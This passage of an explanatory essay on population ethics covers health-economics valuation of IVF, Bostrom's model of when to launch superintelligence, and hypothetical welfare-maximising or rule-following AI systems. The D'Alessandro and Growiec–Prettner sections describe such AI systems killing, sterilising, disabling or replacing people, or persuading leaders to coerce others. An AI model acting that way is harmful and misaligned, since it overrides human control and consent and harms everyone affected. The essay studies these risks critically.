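Luyten, Verbeke and Schokkaert (2022), in *To be or not to be*, would make this practice a rule. They distinguish necessary future lives, which will exist whatever the health service does, from potential ones, which depend on its choice, and would count only the necessary lives. In their reading, existing guidelines implicitly call for counting both, but analysts do not do so consistently, and doing so has counterintuitive implications.

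Counting potential people would also change the value of treatments that have nothing to do with fertility. A girl whose life doctors save may have children, who may have children of their own. If each person is succeeded by one child 30 years later, discounting at 3.5 per cent a year makes each generation worth about 36 per cent of the one before. With all the generations included, saving a newborn is worth about 55 per cent more than her own 25 QALYs. Saving a woman of 60 is unlikely to lead to more children, so an agency that counted potential people consistently would shift money from older patients to younger ones.

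*Valuing infertility treatment* (Keller and Chambers, 2022) supports the rule with an argument from the economist Nancy Devlin. A QALY measures an improvement in a patient's health, and conceiving a child does not improve that child's health, because before conception there was no child to be in worse health. Preventing a death and creating a life are therefore different kinds of benefit. Keller and Chambers add that anyone who counts a child's QALYs as a benefit of IVF must, to be consistent, count the QALYs that contraception prevents as a loss, which they consider ethically problematic.

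The rule needs care when a treatment changes which child is born, as in Parfit's programme of postponed conceptions. On a strict reading, all the children in that case are potential, so the babies' better health does not count as a benefit of the programme. An agency that wants to count it has to read "necessary" more loosely, so that a child is necessary if some child will be born either way.

### Whether leaving them out is neutral

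Devlin's argument shows that a child's existence is not a health improvement, but that existence may still have value. Leaving the child out of the calculation is itself a position on population, as Broome observes of cost-benefit analysis in general. In the example, contraception ranks ahead of IVF because the child is left out.

An agency can reply that its job is to look after patients, and that nobody has asked it to decide how large the population should be. This is a good defence of NICE's rule. Limiting the agency's role in this way also protects women from a health service that might refuse them contraception for the sake of children they do not want. However, the government that sets the agency's budget can't use this defence, because it depends on the agency's limited role. A finance ministry choosing between more IVF and more cancer care can ask whether the additional children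 matter.

Keller and Chambers want health services to fund IVF according to what the public would pay for a birth. In an Australian survey they describe, the average taxpayer would pay $2.23 a year to raise the success rate of each treatment cycle by one percentage point. They divide this by 1 per cent to get $223 per taxpayer for a "statistical baby". The value of one actual birth depends on how many people pay and how many cycles benefit. With 10 million taxpayers and 50,000 cycles, for example, taxpayers would pay $22.3 million for 500 more babies, or about $45,000 each. Willingness to pay captures benefits to parents that QALYs miss, such as a sense of purpose. It may include some value for the child's own life, but only as much as the people surveyed give it.

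GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities, also counts benefits beyond health when it estimates the value of contraception. One of its methods adds up deaths and illness averted, higher consumption and greater reported well-being among people who gain access to contraception.

Other economists value the child as a future taxpayer. *Estimating the government public economic benefits attributed to investing in assisted reproductive*, a South African study, argues that measuring only the parents' quality of life gives the child no economic value and probably undervalues IVF. Connolly, Kotsopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Fiscal Value of Children Conceived from Assisted Reproduction Technology*, take the same approach to public spending on IVF in Australia. In Britain, a campaigner at an event described in PET's *What does the NICE fertility guideline update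 mean for you* (2026) wanted politicians to hear more about the economic effect of having more future taxpayers.

This method counts what a child would give to and take from everyone else, but not the value of the child's own life. Enke priced a prevented birth in the same way, though with a lower discount rate this method can reach the opposite answer. A child who will need expensive care throughout life and never pay tax counts as a loss, however happy that life may be.

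## When to build superintelligence, and what it should maximise

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would be best for people alive today. Future people get no weight in this comparison, just as a health service that counts only existing patients gives no weight to the children it could help them conceive. He finds that people alive today could gain from a launch even if it would very probably kill everyone. This surprised many readers, because he was known for arguing that future generations matter enormously.

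### Why a 97 per cent risk can pass

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

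(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

At a risk of 50 per cent, people can expect 700 more years of life with superintelligence, compared with 40 without it. At 97 per cent, they can still expect 42. The two expectations are equal at a risk of about 97.1 per cent.

The threshold is so high because the average person would lose 40 years of life if the launch failed but gain 1,360 if it succeeded. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. People who refuse the risk will die anyway, and about 170,000 people die every day. But the highest acceptable risk depends heavily on what medicine could achieve. If success added only 20 years to the average life, it would be 33 per cent.

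### How long to wait

A government could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom's next model has three rates: the yearly death rate before launch (*m*₀, or 1 in 40), the death rate after a successful launch (*m*₁, or 1 in 1,400), and the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe (*r*). Life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to

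(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Delaying the launch of superintelligence is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work saves more expected life than ordinary deaths take away. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. The best plan is then to wait a little over nine years and launch at a risk of 19 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. If the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, waiting achieves too little and the best plan is to launch at once.

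The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. Its annual death rate of 1 in 40 would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but the actual figure is 62 million, or 170,000 a day. The real rate is below 1 per cent, though it will rise as today's population ages. With more realistic death rates, the best wait in this example is between 15 and 20 years.

In one of Bostrom's many refinements, each additional year of life counts for less than the one before, as it does for people who would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying now. This lengthens the recommended wait somewhat. Giving priority to the worse off shortens it, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he suggests moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing,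 often for months or a few years, before its full release.

All these dates depend on how quickly safety work reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds a later model around that uncertainty. In one scenario, a plan that puts safety research first cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent, but also reduces the value of AI services over five years by 13 per cent.

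### Adding future generations

On the total view, longer lives are worth much less than they are in Bostrom's model. If the population stays the same size, a person who lives for 1,400 years replaces many people who would otherwise have lived one after another, so the total number of years lived does not change. Superintelligence can still add better lives, more people or protection from other dangers.

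If superintelligence only made life twice as good, present people could accept a risk of losing everything of up to 98.6 per cent, because they would gain both longer and better lives. A totalist would accept at most 50 per cent, because an even chance of a world twice as good has the same expected value as the world without superintelligence.

A totalist might still accept a very high risk if the only alternative were never to build superintelligence. If other dangers would probably destroy humanity within a few thousand years, and superintelligence could prevent that for a million years, even a small chance of success might be worth taking. But when waiting is possible, the total view favours waiting much longer. In the earlier example, the risk from AI starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. If other dangers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity in any year, and a successful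 launch would remove them, the best plan for the long future is to wait about 38 years, until the risk from AI is just under 1 per cent. Under Bostrom's assumptions, that delay would cut the life expectancy of people alive today from 910 years to about 565.

Bostrom (2003) had already described this conflict. He argued that if humanity's future could last for billions of years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Someone who counts only existing people must also worry about those who will die during the delay. A critical-level view would lead to much the same advice as the total view if future lives are well above the critical level.

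### Objections and replies

Bostrom acknowledges that he leaves future generations to later work and sets aside other issues, such as the moral status of digital minds. He says the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody fully controls when superintelligence is built, and a badly designed pause could push development into secret projects, lead to oppressive enforcement or become permanent.

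In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says he does not think these disclaimers are enough. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this part of the analysis first, when policymakers might act on it. He also argues that the analysis misrepresents the people it counts, since many people alive today care about what happens after they die. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives, but only for those already alive, and thinks that grandparents' wish for a later launch and young people's wish to save their parents roughly cancel out.

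Bostrom has replied that he would not endorse the existing-people view all things considered, but sees it as part of a more plausible position. He adds that philosophers routinely work out a theory's implications without accepting it, as he did with the opposite assumption in his earlier papers. This is a fair defence of the exercise, but even a little concern for later generations changes the result a great deal. In the example, if people gave up a tenth of their 910 expected years, they could wait nearly 20 years instead of nine, which would reduce the risk of extinction at launch from 19 per cent to about 6.

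Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. If a government could give 3 per cent of people 1,400 more years by killing the other 97 per cent, chosen by lottery, everyone's life expectancy beforehand would be 42 years, the same as in the gamble with a 97 per cent risk of killing everyone. Almost everyone would call the lottery mass murder. Yet anyone who cares about future generations should think the gamble has the worse expected outcome, because the lottery leaves about 240 million survivors who could rebuild.

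Bostrom replies that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and was not meant to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He also suggests that killing people at random may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. A lottery that gives everyone the same chance still leaves some people dead and others with enormously long lives, which matters to anyone who cares about equal outcomes.

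His distinction between killing and allowing is a side constraint, and it helps a government that declines to stop AI research more than a company that launches the system. The company would expose eight billion people to a risk of death that they have not agreed to, whereas Bostrom's heart patient agreed to the operation. Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A constraint of this kind would rule out an unapproved launch whether the risk was 19 per cent or 97 per cent. It could not forbid every risk that people have not agreed to, because that would rule out building roads. Constraints would also limit what a government may do to enforce a pause.

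### What an AI would do with each formula

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also ask how much extinction risk a planner should accept, but they measure the benefit as consumption instead of years of life. In one example, AI raises economic growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year and the planner discounts the future at 3 per cent. If welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45 per cent. If the value of extra consumption falls somewhat faster, so that welfare has an upper limit, the planner accepts at most 0.28 per cent. Growiec and Prettner consider the second case more realistic.

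They then ask what an AI would do if it controlled the economy and maximised a social welfare function. At each moment, their general formula gives the score

*N*^*ν* × *u*([Σ *cᵢ*^*μ*]^(1/*μ*)),

where *N* is the number of people, *cᵢ* is each person's consumption and *u* converts consumption into welfare. The full objective adds these scores over time, with less weight on later years and on futures that humanity is less likely to reach.

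The parameter *μ* (mu) sets how much inequality matters. Suppose two people could consume 8 and 2, or 5 each. When *μ* is 1, the expression in square brackets is 10 either way, so the AI has no reason to redistribute. When *μ* is −1, the expression is 1.6 for the unequal split and 2.5 for the equal one. As *μ* falls without limit, only the poorest person's consumption counts.

The parameter *ν* (nu) sets how much population size matters, from 0 for the average view to 1 for the total view. Growiec and Prettner conclude that an AI with *ν* at 0 would favour a smaller population. This follows only if *u* is the welfare of a typical person. The printed formula uses everyone's combined consumption, which would make such an AI indifferent to population size. Suppose output is fixed and shared equally, and welfare is the square root of consumption. Halving the population then doubles each person's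 consumption and raises their welfare by 41 per cent. The score the AI maximises rises by 41 per cent with *ν* at 0, stays the same with *ν* at one half, and falls by 29 per cent with *ν* at 1.

Treating output as fixed is reasonable here because machines would do all the work. An additional person today can raise the average by working or inventing something, but in a fully automated economy everybody would consume without producing, like the infant in Enke's calculation.

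Growiec and Prettner warn that the AI's methods might range from birth control to killing. The case for killing depends on averaging within each period, which leaves out people once they are dead. If the AI instead averaged over everyone alive at the start, the dead would count as zero, and killing half the people would reduce the average to 0.71 times its original value. Preventing births would still raise the average of those who lived. A ban on killing and forced sterilisation would rule out the worst methods under either average, but the AI could still discourage births by making children expensive.

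At the other extreme, Growiec and Prettner expect an AI that maximises total welfare to create as many people as possible, with lives barely worth living. If resources are fixed, though, it would stop sooner, because each newcomer leaves less for everyone else. It would stop adding people when that loss equalled the newcomer's own welfare. With logarithmic welfare, this happens when each person has about 2.7 times the consumption at which a life is neutral. Most people would still prefer present living standards. The AI might also force women to have children, as Romania did, unless a constraint prevented it.

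Even an AI that cared about human welfare would therefore have values of *μ* and *ν* that some people reject. Making it uncertain about the right values might make its choices less extreme, but would not by itself rule out any method.

### Replacing people with happier beings

If machines can have welfare, the total view also faces the replacement objection. Suppose eight billion people could each expect 6 units of welfare from the rest of their lives, and an AI could painlessly kill them and use their resources to create eight billion artificial beings with 9 units each. The total view favours this exchange, because the deaths would remove 48 billion units and the new beings would add 72 billion. The same reasoning made an infant's death seem unimportant if the parents would have another child.

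The exchange is not worth making on the existing-people view, because only the loss of 48 billion units counts. It is also not worth making on a critical-level view if the critical level is above 3, since the newcomers would then add less than 48 billion units.

A totalist can reply that nobody could be sure the artificial beings felt anything. If the chance that they did were less than two-thirds, keeping the people would have the higher expected total. But there could be far more artificial beings. By Bostrom's 2003 estimates, the stars in our region of the universe could support about 10²³ biological people at a time, or computers running 10³⁸ simulated human lives a century. At that scale, even a small chance that simulated minds are conscious could outweigh the welfare of everyone now alive.

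Another reply is that there is room for both. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) discusses a case from an earlier book by Bostrom in which an AI could turn all human matter into "hedonium", a substance arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Bostrom would keep a small corner of the universe for humans, even if that meant slightly less total value. This is sensible, but it departs from the total view, which would give that corner to hedonium too.

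A side constraint against killing gives a firmer answer, because it forbids killing people no matter what would replace them. It does not cover a gradual replacement in which people freely choose to create artificial successors instead of having children, so someone who objects to that needs another reason. D'Alessandro cites the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined wise and benevolent aliens concluding that the universe would be better without us. Williams thought we would be right to resist them out of loyalty to humanity, a loyalty that none of the four welfare formulas includes.

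### A rule-following AI that opposes births

D'Alessandro argues that giving an AI moral rules instead of a welfare formula can also lead to a world without people. He considers deontology, a family of moral theories based on duties and limits on action. Many versions hold that the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them.

To show where this can lead, D'Alessandro sets out a version of an argument against having children associated with the philosopher David Benatar. It takes five steps:

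1. Having a child creates a person who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing the pain is a harm, and causing the pleasure is a benefit.
3. A harmful act is permissible only if its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
4. The expected benefits of a life are not dramatically greater than its harms.
5. Having a child is therefore impermissible.

For example, suppose a rule requires benefits to be at least ten times as large as harms. A life with 60 units of good and 10 of bad is well worth living, but creating it would break the rule.

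The second step is open to doubt. If harming people means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, creating someone with a good life does not harm them, as the non-identity problem suggests. The third step can also be weakened. If benefits need only be twice as large as harms, the life in the example easily meets that requirement. But D'Alessandro points out that the closer harms and benefits come to equal weight, the less the theory differs from simply seeking good outcomes.

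An AI that accepted the conclusion might only refuse to help with fertility treatment, since on the usual understanding of deontology, each agent must follow the rules itself and need not force others to. D'Alessandro describes two ways the AI could still become dangerous. It might expect people to use it to settle other planets and create vast numbers of new lives, and decide to disable ten billion people now to avoid taking part in far more wrongs later. Or it might want everyone to stop having children, and bring this about by means it considered permissible, such as non-lethal sterilisation or persuading a few leaders who would then coerce everyone else.

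D'Alessandro explains why absolute prohibitions, the obvious remedy, are hard to write. A ban on every act with some chance of causing serious harm would forbid almost everything. If the ban applies only above a certain probability, the cut-off is arbitrary. The AI also needs guidance for cases where every option breaks the ban, so that it would, for example, choose a thousand deaths over human extinction.

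A narrower rule against sterilising people without their consent avoids some of these problems, because an AI can nearly always comply by not acting. The rule would have to apply to each act, so that the AI could not justify one sterilisation as a way to prevent many later wrongs. It would also have to forbid the AI from asking officials to carry out such sterilisations. Persuasion is harder to deal with. A ban on manipulation would help only if it could distinguish manipulation from honest argument by an extremely persuasive AI, and D'Alessandro doubts that anyone can draw that line well.

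## AI systems now used for prediction, surveillance and advice

Governments already use software in decisions about births, though it is far simpler than the AI that Bostrom and D'Alessandro imagine. In April 2018 Juan Manuel Urtubey, the governor of Salta in northern Argentina, said on television that technology could identify girls who were "86 per cent predestined" to have a teenage pregnancy. He said it could do this five or six years ahead and give their names and addresses.

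### Predicting teenage pregnancy in Salta

Salta's Ministry of Early Childhood developed the system with Microsoft. According to *Predictive puericulture in Argentina* (Hagerty, Aranda and Jemio, 2023), the ministry gathered the data through home interviews in 2016 and 2017, mainly in poor districts of the provincial capital. For each girl or young woman aged 10 to 19, interviewers recorded her age, ethnicity, country of origin, neighbourhood and any disability, and whether she was or had been pregnant. They also recorded how many people lived in the home, whether the bathroom had hot water and whether the head of the household had dropped out of school. They did not seek this information from boys or men, and apparently asked nothing about contraception, sex education or sexual violence.

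*What Artificial Intelligence is hiding* (Balmaceda, Pedace and Schleider, 2023) reports that the survey reached just under 300,000 people, including 12,692 girls in this age group. For minors, the interviewers obtained consent from the "head of family", not from the girl herself. Families may also have found it hard to refuse. WIRED's *The Case of the Creepy Algorithm That ‘Predicted’ Teen Pregnancy* (2022) quotes Ana Pérez Declercq, director of an observatory of violence against women, as saying that families relied on the same ministry for vaccinations and free milk.

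The governor's 86 per cent was the supposed chance that a particular girl would become pregnant. A ministry official said that the model's precision was close to 90 per cent in a pilot, and WIRED reports that the developers claimed 98.2 per cent of its predictions were correct. Such figures are of little use on their own, because if one girl in ten had been pregnant, a program that flagged nobody would have been right 90 per cent of the time.

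Eticas Foundation's *Microsoft partners with Argentinian Province to predict teenage pregnancies and school drop-outs* reports that the system wrongly labelled 15 per cent of the sample as high-risk. Among 12,692 girls, that would be about 1,900. The governor said officials had to go and find "almost 500", roughly a quarter of that number, so the two figures are very unlikely to describe the same list.

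LIAA, an artificial intelligence laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires, examined a description of the method that a Microsoft employee had posted online. Its *About the automatic prediction of teenage pregnancies* (2019) explains why the accuracy test was invalid. A fair test uses records that were not used to train the program. Few girls in the data had been pregnant, so the developer used a standard technique to create extra records of pregnant girls by copying real ones with small changes. The developer did this before dividing the records at random into training and test sets, so near-copies of the same girl's record could end up in both.

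Suppose the training set includes the record of a pregnant 16-year-old who lives in the El Milagro neighbourhood with four other people and has hot water. If the test set contains a near-copy of that record, the program can get the answer right by memorising the original, without having learned anything that applies to other girls. LIAA concluded that nobody could know the system's true accuracy.

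Even a valid test could not have supported the governor's claim, because the survey recorded a girl's circumstances and her pregnancies at the same time. To predict a pregnancy five or six years ahead, a program must be trained on records made five or six years before other girls became pregnant. At best, Salta's system could identify girls who were or had been pregnant, which the interviewers had already asked about. LIAA also doubted the answers, since families often hide teenage pregnancies or end them in secret. If one community hides more of them than another, the program will rate girls in the more open community as being at greater risk.

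Even with a perfect forecast, the ministry would have had to decide how to use it. Officials might have offered contraception to the girls on the list, or tried to ensure that those who became pregnant gave birth. Argentina's Congress was debating whether to legalise abortion, which both the governor and the minister in charge of the programme opposed. The programme's partners included the CONIN Foundation, whose founder, the paediatrician Abel Albino, also campaigned against contraception. That July he told a hearing on the abortion bill that Argentina was "dangerously empty" and needed people.

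A programme to prevent teenage pregnancies therefore had a partner whose founder wanted more births, although Hagerty and colleagues say the extent of his personal involvement is unknown. The same list of names could have been used to prevent pregnancies or to encourage them. The provincial government never explained what it would do after the system flagged a girl.

The World Wide Web Foundation, which studied the system in 2018, urged the ministry to publish a technical report, document the effects and explain how the model was supposed to help. The ministry did none of this. Balmaceda and colleagues say that a new administration ended the programme after the 2019 elections, but WIRED wrote in 2022 that it was unclear whether the programme had stopped. By then Salta had shared the system with other Argentine provinces and with Colombia. Nobody has published any results, so there is no way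 to tell whether the system prevented any pregnancies.

### Birth violations in Xinjiang's police records

A leaked list from Aksu prefecture in Xinjiang, north-western China, names more than 2,000 detainees, all apparently Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) found that the reasons for detention included having had more children than the family planning policy allowed, studying the Quran without permission and calling a relative abroad.

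The list refers repeatedly to a police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits, and flags people whose behaviour the authorities consider abnormal, such as those who use too much electricity or use a phone registered to someone else. It then sends an officer instructions to investigate. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a security company reverse-engineered a copy of the officers' phone app. Much of the system seemed to consist of simple rules, such as "if the driver is not the car's registered owner, investigate". The researchers could not examine the central system, which may do more.

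The platform flagged people, but officials questioned them, judged them and sent them to camps, apparently without involving courts or prosecutors. The platform had flagged most people on the Aksu list for their relationships, communications or travel. Having too many children was also a reason for detention, but that reason seems to have come from the officials rather than the platform. They would not have needed the platform to discover these births, because Chinese agencies already kept detailed records of families and women's contraception.

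Another leaked document, from Karakax county, shows more clearly how often officials cited birth violations. In *The Karakax List*, Zenz (2020) analysed its records of 311 interned people and many of their relatives and acquaintances. He checked the identities of 337 people on the list against other sources. Of the 484 people it records as sent for "re-education", 116 were there for being untrustworthy, 101 for reasons connected with religion, 94 for links abroad and only 24 for a formal crime, according to Catholic News Agency's *Xinjiang officials admit large drop in birth rate*. Breaking the birth limits was the most common reason, as Amnesty International's *Reasons for detention* also notes. But Zenz, quoted by Catholic News Agency, adds that no category dominated and that officials often cited birth violations together with other reasons, typically religious ones.

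All 311 main cases on the Karakax list were relatives of people who had gone abroad and not returned. They were already under suspicion, so the figures cannot be used to estimate how common such detentions were across Xinjiang. The list shows that officials weighed each case in detail. They recorded a person's family, neighbours and religious upbringing, and eventually recommended release for about three-quarters of the 311. Release usually meant some form of forced labour or, less often, close supervision.

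Detaining parents can prevent later births by separating couples or frightening others, but their children lose a parent, usually for at least a year.

Quotas seem to have had a similar effect in Xinjiang to the one they had in India's sterilisation campaign. An official told Human Rights Watch that at first he and his colleagues arrested people for offences such as spreading terrorist videos. Once every area had an arrest quota, they also took in drunkards, people who argued with their neighbours and people they considered lazy, and accused them all of extremism. Later, officials had more checks to carry out than they could manage, so they asked leading questions and reported that everything was fine. The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, which gave them a reason to fill in the forms whether or not the answers were true.

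China's government rejects this account. It calls the camps vocational training centres and says its technology keeps Xinjiang safe by targeting criminals precisely. In a 2019 white paper, it said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists there since 2014. In 2022 the UN human rights office described large-scale arbitrary detention and possible crimes against humanity, and China's mission in Geneva immediately published a long rebuttal, according to *Five key allegations in the UN's Xinjiang report*. Xinjiang officials acknowledge that the region's birth rate has fallen sharply and attribute this to family planning. Women who say they were detained in Xinjiang have described forced abortions and contraceptive implants.

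The claim of precision is hard to reconcile with the leaked lists. Officials in Aksu gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about a tenth of the detentions, but did not accuse any of those people of planning, supporting or committing violence. Most of them were detained because they were related to someone else under suspicion.

### Testing the moral views of language models

An official can also ask a moral question of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model cannot detain anyone, but its answer may reflect moral leanings that neither the official nor the developer has examined. Researchers have tried to measure these leanings in several ways.

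In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure how utilitarian people are. Respondents rate their agreement with each of nine statements from 1 to 7. Five of the statements concern impartial beneficence, the idea that we should help whoever benefits most, even if we have to make sacrifices. One of these is that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need if giving it away would do a great deal of good. The other four concern instrumental harm, such as letting innocent people die as collateral damage when this saves more people overall.

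A model's answers can change with the wording of a question and which option comes first. Marraffini and colleagues therefore wrote six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed, and asked each question ten times in each version. This gave 540 answers per model, which they averaged. They also had an AI write new statements, kept 90 after three experts on utilitarianism reviewed them, and gave these to nine of the models. The results were similar.

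In an earlier study, 282 people averaged 3.65 for impartial beneficence and 3.31 for instrumental harm. Most of the models were more demanding than people about helping strangers and less willing to accept harm. Of the 14 models with usable scores for beneficence, ten were significantly above the human average and two below it. Of the 11 with usable scores for harm, nine were significantly below it. Larger models tended to be closer to people on beneficence. For example, Google's small Gemma model averaged 6.14, while one version of GPT-4 averaged 3.64.

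A model with low tolerance for harm would probably advise against a campaign like India's, even if told that the campaign would reduce poverty. But a model that agrees with an abstract statement may still give bad advice in a complicated case. These models also date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well answer differently.

*MoReBench* (2025) comes closer to testing advice, because it grades a model's reasoning rather than its conclusion. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas. In more than half, the AI advises a person, and in the rest it must act on its own. Fifty-three people trained in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, at least 20 for each dilemma. A criterion might be that the model identifies everyone affected, or that it explains how it weighs one consideration against another. Each criterion has a weight from 3 (critical to a good answer) to −3 (critically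 harmful). A response scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it does the reverse.

To check whether the criteria favoured one side, experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets received almost the same average score. Another AI model does the grading, and its scores agreed reasonably well with those of human graders in a sample of 100 scenarios.

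The benchmark's results suggest that a capable model is not necessarily a good moral adviser. Neither a model's size nor its scores in mathematics, coding and science predicted how well it reasoned about the dilemmas. A separate set of 150 examples tested whether models could reason within five moral theories. The models favoured some theories, such as Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and Immanuel Kant's ethics of duty, and *MoReBench* suggests that common training methods may have caused this.

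This bias could affect advice about births. Bentham's theory adds up pleasures and pains, so it leads naturally to the total view. Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, another of the five, whether an act is right depends on whether anyone could reasonably object to the principle behind it, and a person who is never created cannot object to anything. An adviser that reasons more fluently in Bentham's terms than in Scanlon's may argue better for creating more people than for not creating them, even if it mentions both theories.

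### Simulated philosophers agree too much

An official who doesn't trust a single answer might ask a model to imitate a panel of experts. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, tested how well this works. They gave seven models the profiles of 277 professional philosophers, including where and when each had earned a doctorate and what they specialised in. They asked the models to answer 100 philosophical questions as each person would, then compared the results with the philosophers' own published answers.

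On a scale from 0 for rejecting a view to 1 for accepting it, the real philosophers' answers to a question had an average variance of 0.062, which was 1.4 to 2.4 times the models' figures of 0.026 to 0.043. A philosopher's answer was typically about 0.25 from the average, compared with 0.16 for the most uniform model.

The models also tended to portray specialists in the same field as agreeing. Training one of them on an earlier survey of philosophers made the connections between its answers more realistic but the answers even less varied.

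Part of this gap probably comes from the method. Shi and Haupt used a setting that makes a model give its most likely answer every time. If 60 of 100 philosophers with similar profiles accept a view, a model that gives each a 60 per cent chance of accepting it may still answer "accept" for all 100. The same model might describe the disagreement quite accurately if asked how divided philosophers are. The comparison is also uneven, since the philosophers had answered only 19 per cent of the questions, mostly in their own fields, while the models answered 36 to 70 per cent.

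The result is still a good reason not to use simulated panels to measure expert opinion. Suppose a health ministry wanted to know whether philosophers think a child not yet conceived should count in its budget. If a model produced 100 imaginary philosophers and 90 of them said no, the ministry might treat the question as nearly settled, even though the model had only repeated the most common answer.

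### Finding out how a model values additional people

A score for impartial beneficence does not show how a model would compare populations of different sizes. Someone can care equally about all the people who will ever live and still think that creating more people is neither good nor bad. A good score for moral reasoning also does not show which of two populations the model would recommend.

The four plans for the imaginary country could serve as a simple test of AI models. On Dasgupta's view, the welfare of newcomers, the people who might be created, gets a fraction of the weight of existing people's welfare, and the best plan changes from D to B to C as that fraction rises. A model's choice of plan would therefore imply an exchange rate between the two groups' welfare. At a weight of 20 per cent, for example, five units of newcomers' welfare make up for one unit lost by existing people.

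One choice would not identify the model's view, since a critical-level view can also favour Plan B. A researcher could then ask the model whether Plan B would be better with another ten million people at a welfare level of 2, if nobody else were affected. The addition makes the outcome worse on a critical-level view with a critical level of 2.5, but better on the weighted view, because even a small fraction of a good life counts in favour.

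Exchange rates of this kind are meaningful only if the choices behind them are stable, and there is reason to doubt that they would be. Marraffini and colleagues found that models' answers to their questionnaire changed significantly with the wording of the instructions, and they discarded five of their 30 measurements because the answers were too inconsistent. If a model picked Plan B when it was listed first and Plan C when the order was reversed, it would seem to give newcomers more weight the second time, and a researcher who asked only once would mistake an effect of the order for a moral view.

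Forcing a model to choose is also a problem, because Plans B and C can be unranked on a critical-range theory. A model that reasoned this way would have no exchange rate, but its forced choices would still produce one. A better test would let the model answer that neither plan is better, and would check whether its choices stayed the same when the plans had different names or the populations were ten times larger.

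A leaning revealed by such a test would not necessarily change an official's moral opinions. If a model's advice openly stated that the country should have sixty million more people because their lives would be good, the official could recognise this as a moral claim and reject it. A leaning is harder to notice in an assumption or a forecast. Two models that set the zero level differently could rank Plan B and Plan C differently by total welfare, even if neither model's output contained a moral argument. Asking a second model is a weak safeguard if both were trained on similar text. People in the experiment with municipal forecasts relied heavily on advice from two AI systems, so a shared error could easily outweigh an official's better judgement.

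## Why no single welfare formula satisfies every condition

Testing an AI system could reveal which welfare formula its advice follows, but every known formula conflicts with something most people believe about populations. For this reason, the computer scientist Peter Eckersley argued in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not maximise a fixed function that ranks every outcome.

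Eckersley was concerned mainly with systems whose job is to make choices between lives, and less with self-driving cars, which almost never face such a choice deliberately. A program that allocates doctors' time, laboratory tests and money has to trade off how long people live, how well they live and whether they have children. The problem remains if the program uses quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), or if officials who rigidly apply the same formula replace it. Today's systems make only small decisions, but Eckersley points out that the same conflicts arise in those, and that people can approve a series of them without noticing where it leads.

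### Four conditions that conflict

Eckersley's argument relies on theorems by Arrhenius, each of which shows that certain appealing conditions cannot all hold. The simplest theorem Eckersley uses has four conditions, which compare populations that differ only in size and welfare.

- Quality: there is a population of equally well-off people with excellent lives that is at least as good as any population, however large, with lives barely worth living.
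- Dominance addition: if everyone's welfare rises and some people with lives worth living are added, the outcome is no worse.
- Inequality aversion: take any three welfare levels and any group at the highest. For some larger number of people at the lowest level, it would be at least as good if everyone in both groups were at the middle level.
- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.

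Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives a proof that needs only five welfare levels. Let 10 and 11 stand for excellent lives, and 1, 2 and 3 for lives barely worth living. Suppose ten million people at level 10 form the kind of population the quality condition describes.

1. By dominance addition, ten million people at 11 together with ninety million at 1 are at least as good as ten million at 10.
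2. By inequality aversion, a hundred million people at 2 are at least as good as that mixture.
3. By egalitarian dominance, a hundred million people at 3 are better than a hundred million at 2.
4. By the quality condition, ten million people at 10 are at least as good as a hundred million at 3.

The first three steps together imply that a hundred million people at 3 are better than ten million at 10, and the fourth contradicts this. The figure of ninety million, which keeps total welfare the same before and after the equalising step, is only an example. Anyone who gives equality less weight can use a larger number, and the contradiction remains because the quality condition covers populations of every size.

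This is a stronger version of Parfit's mere addition paradox. The addition is harder to object to here because it raises the original people's welfare from 10 to 11, whereas in Parfit's version they gained nothing.

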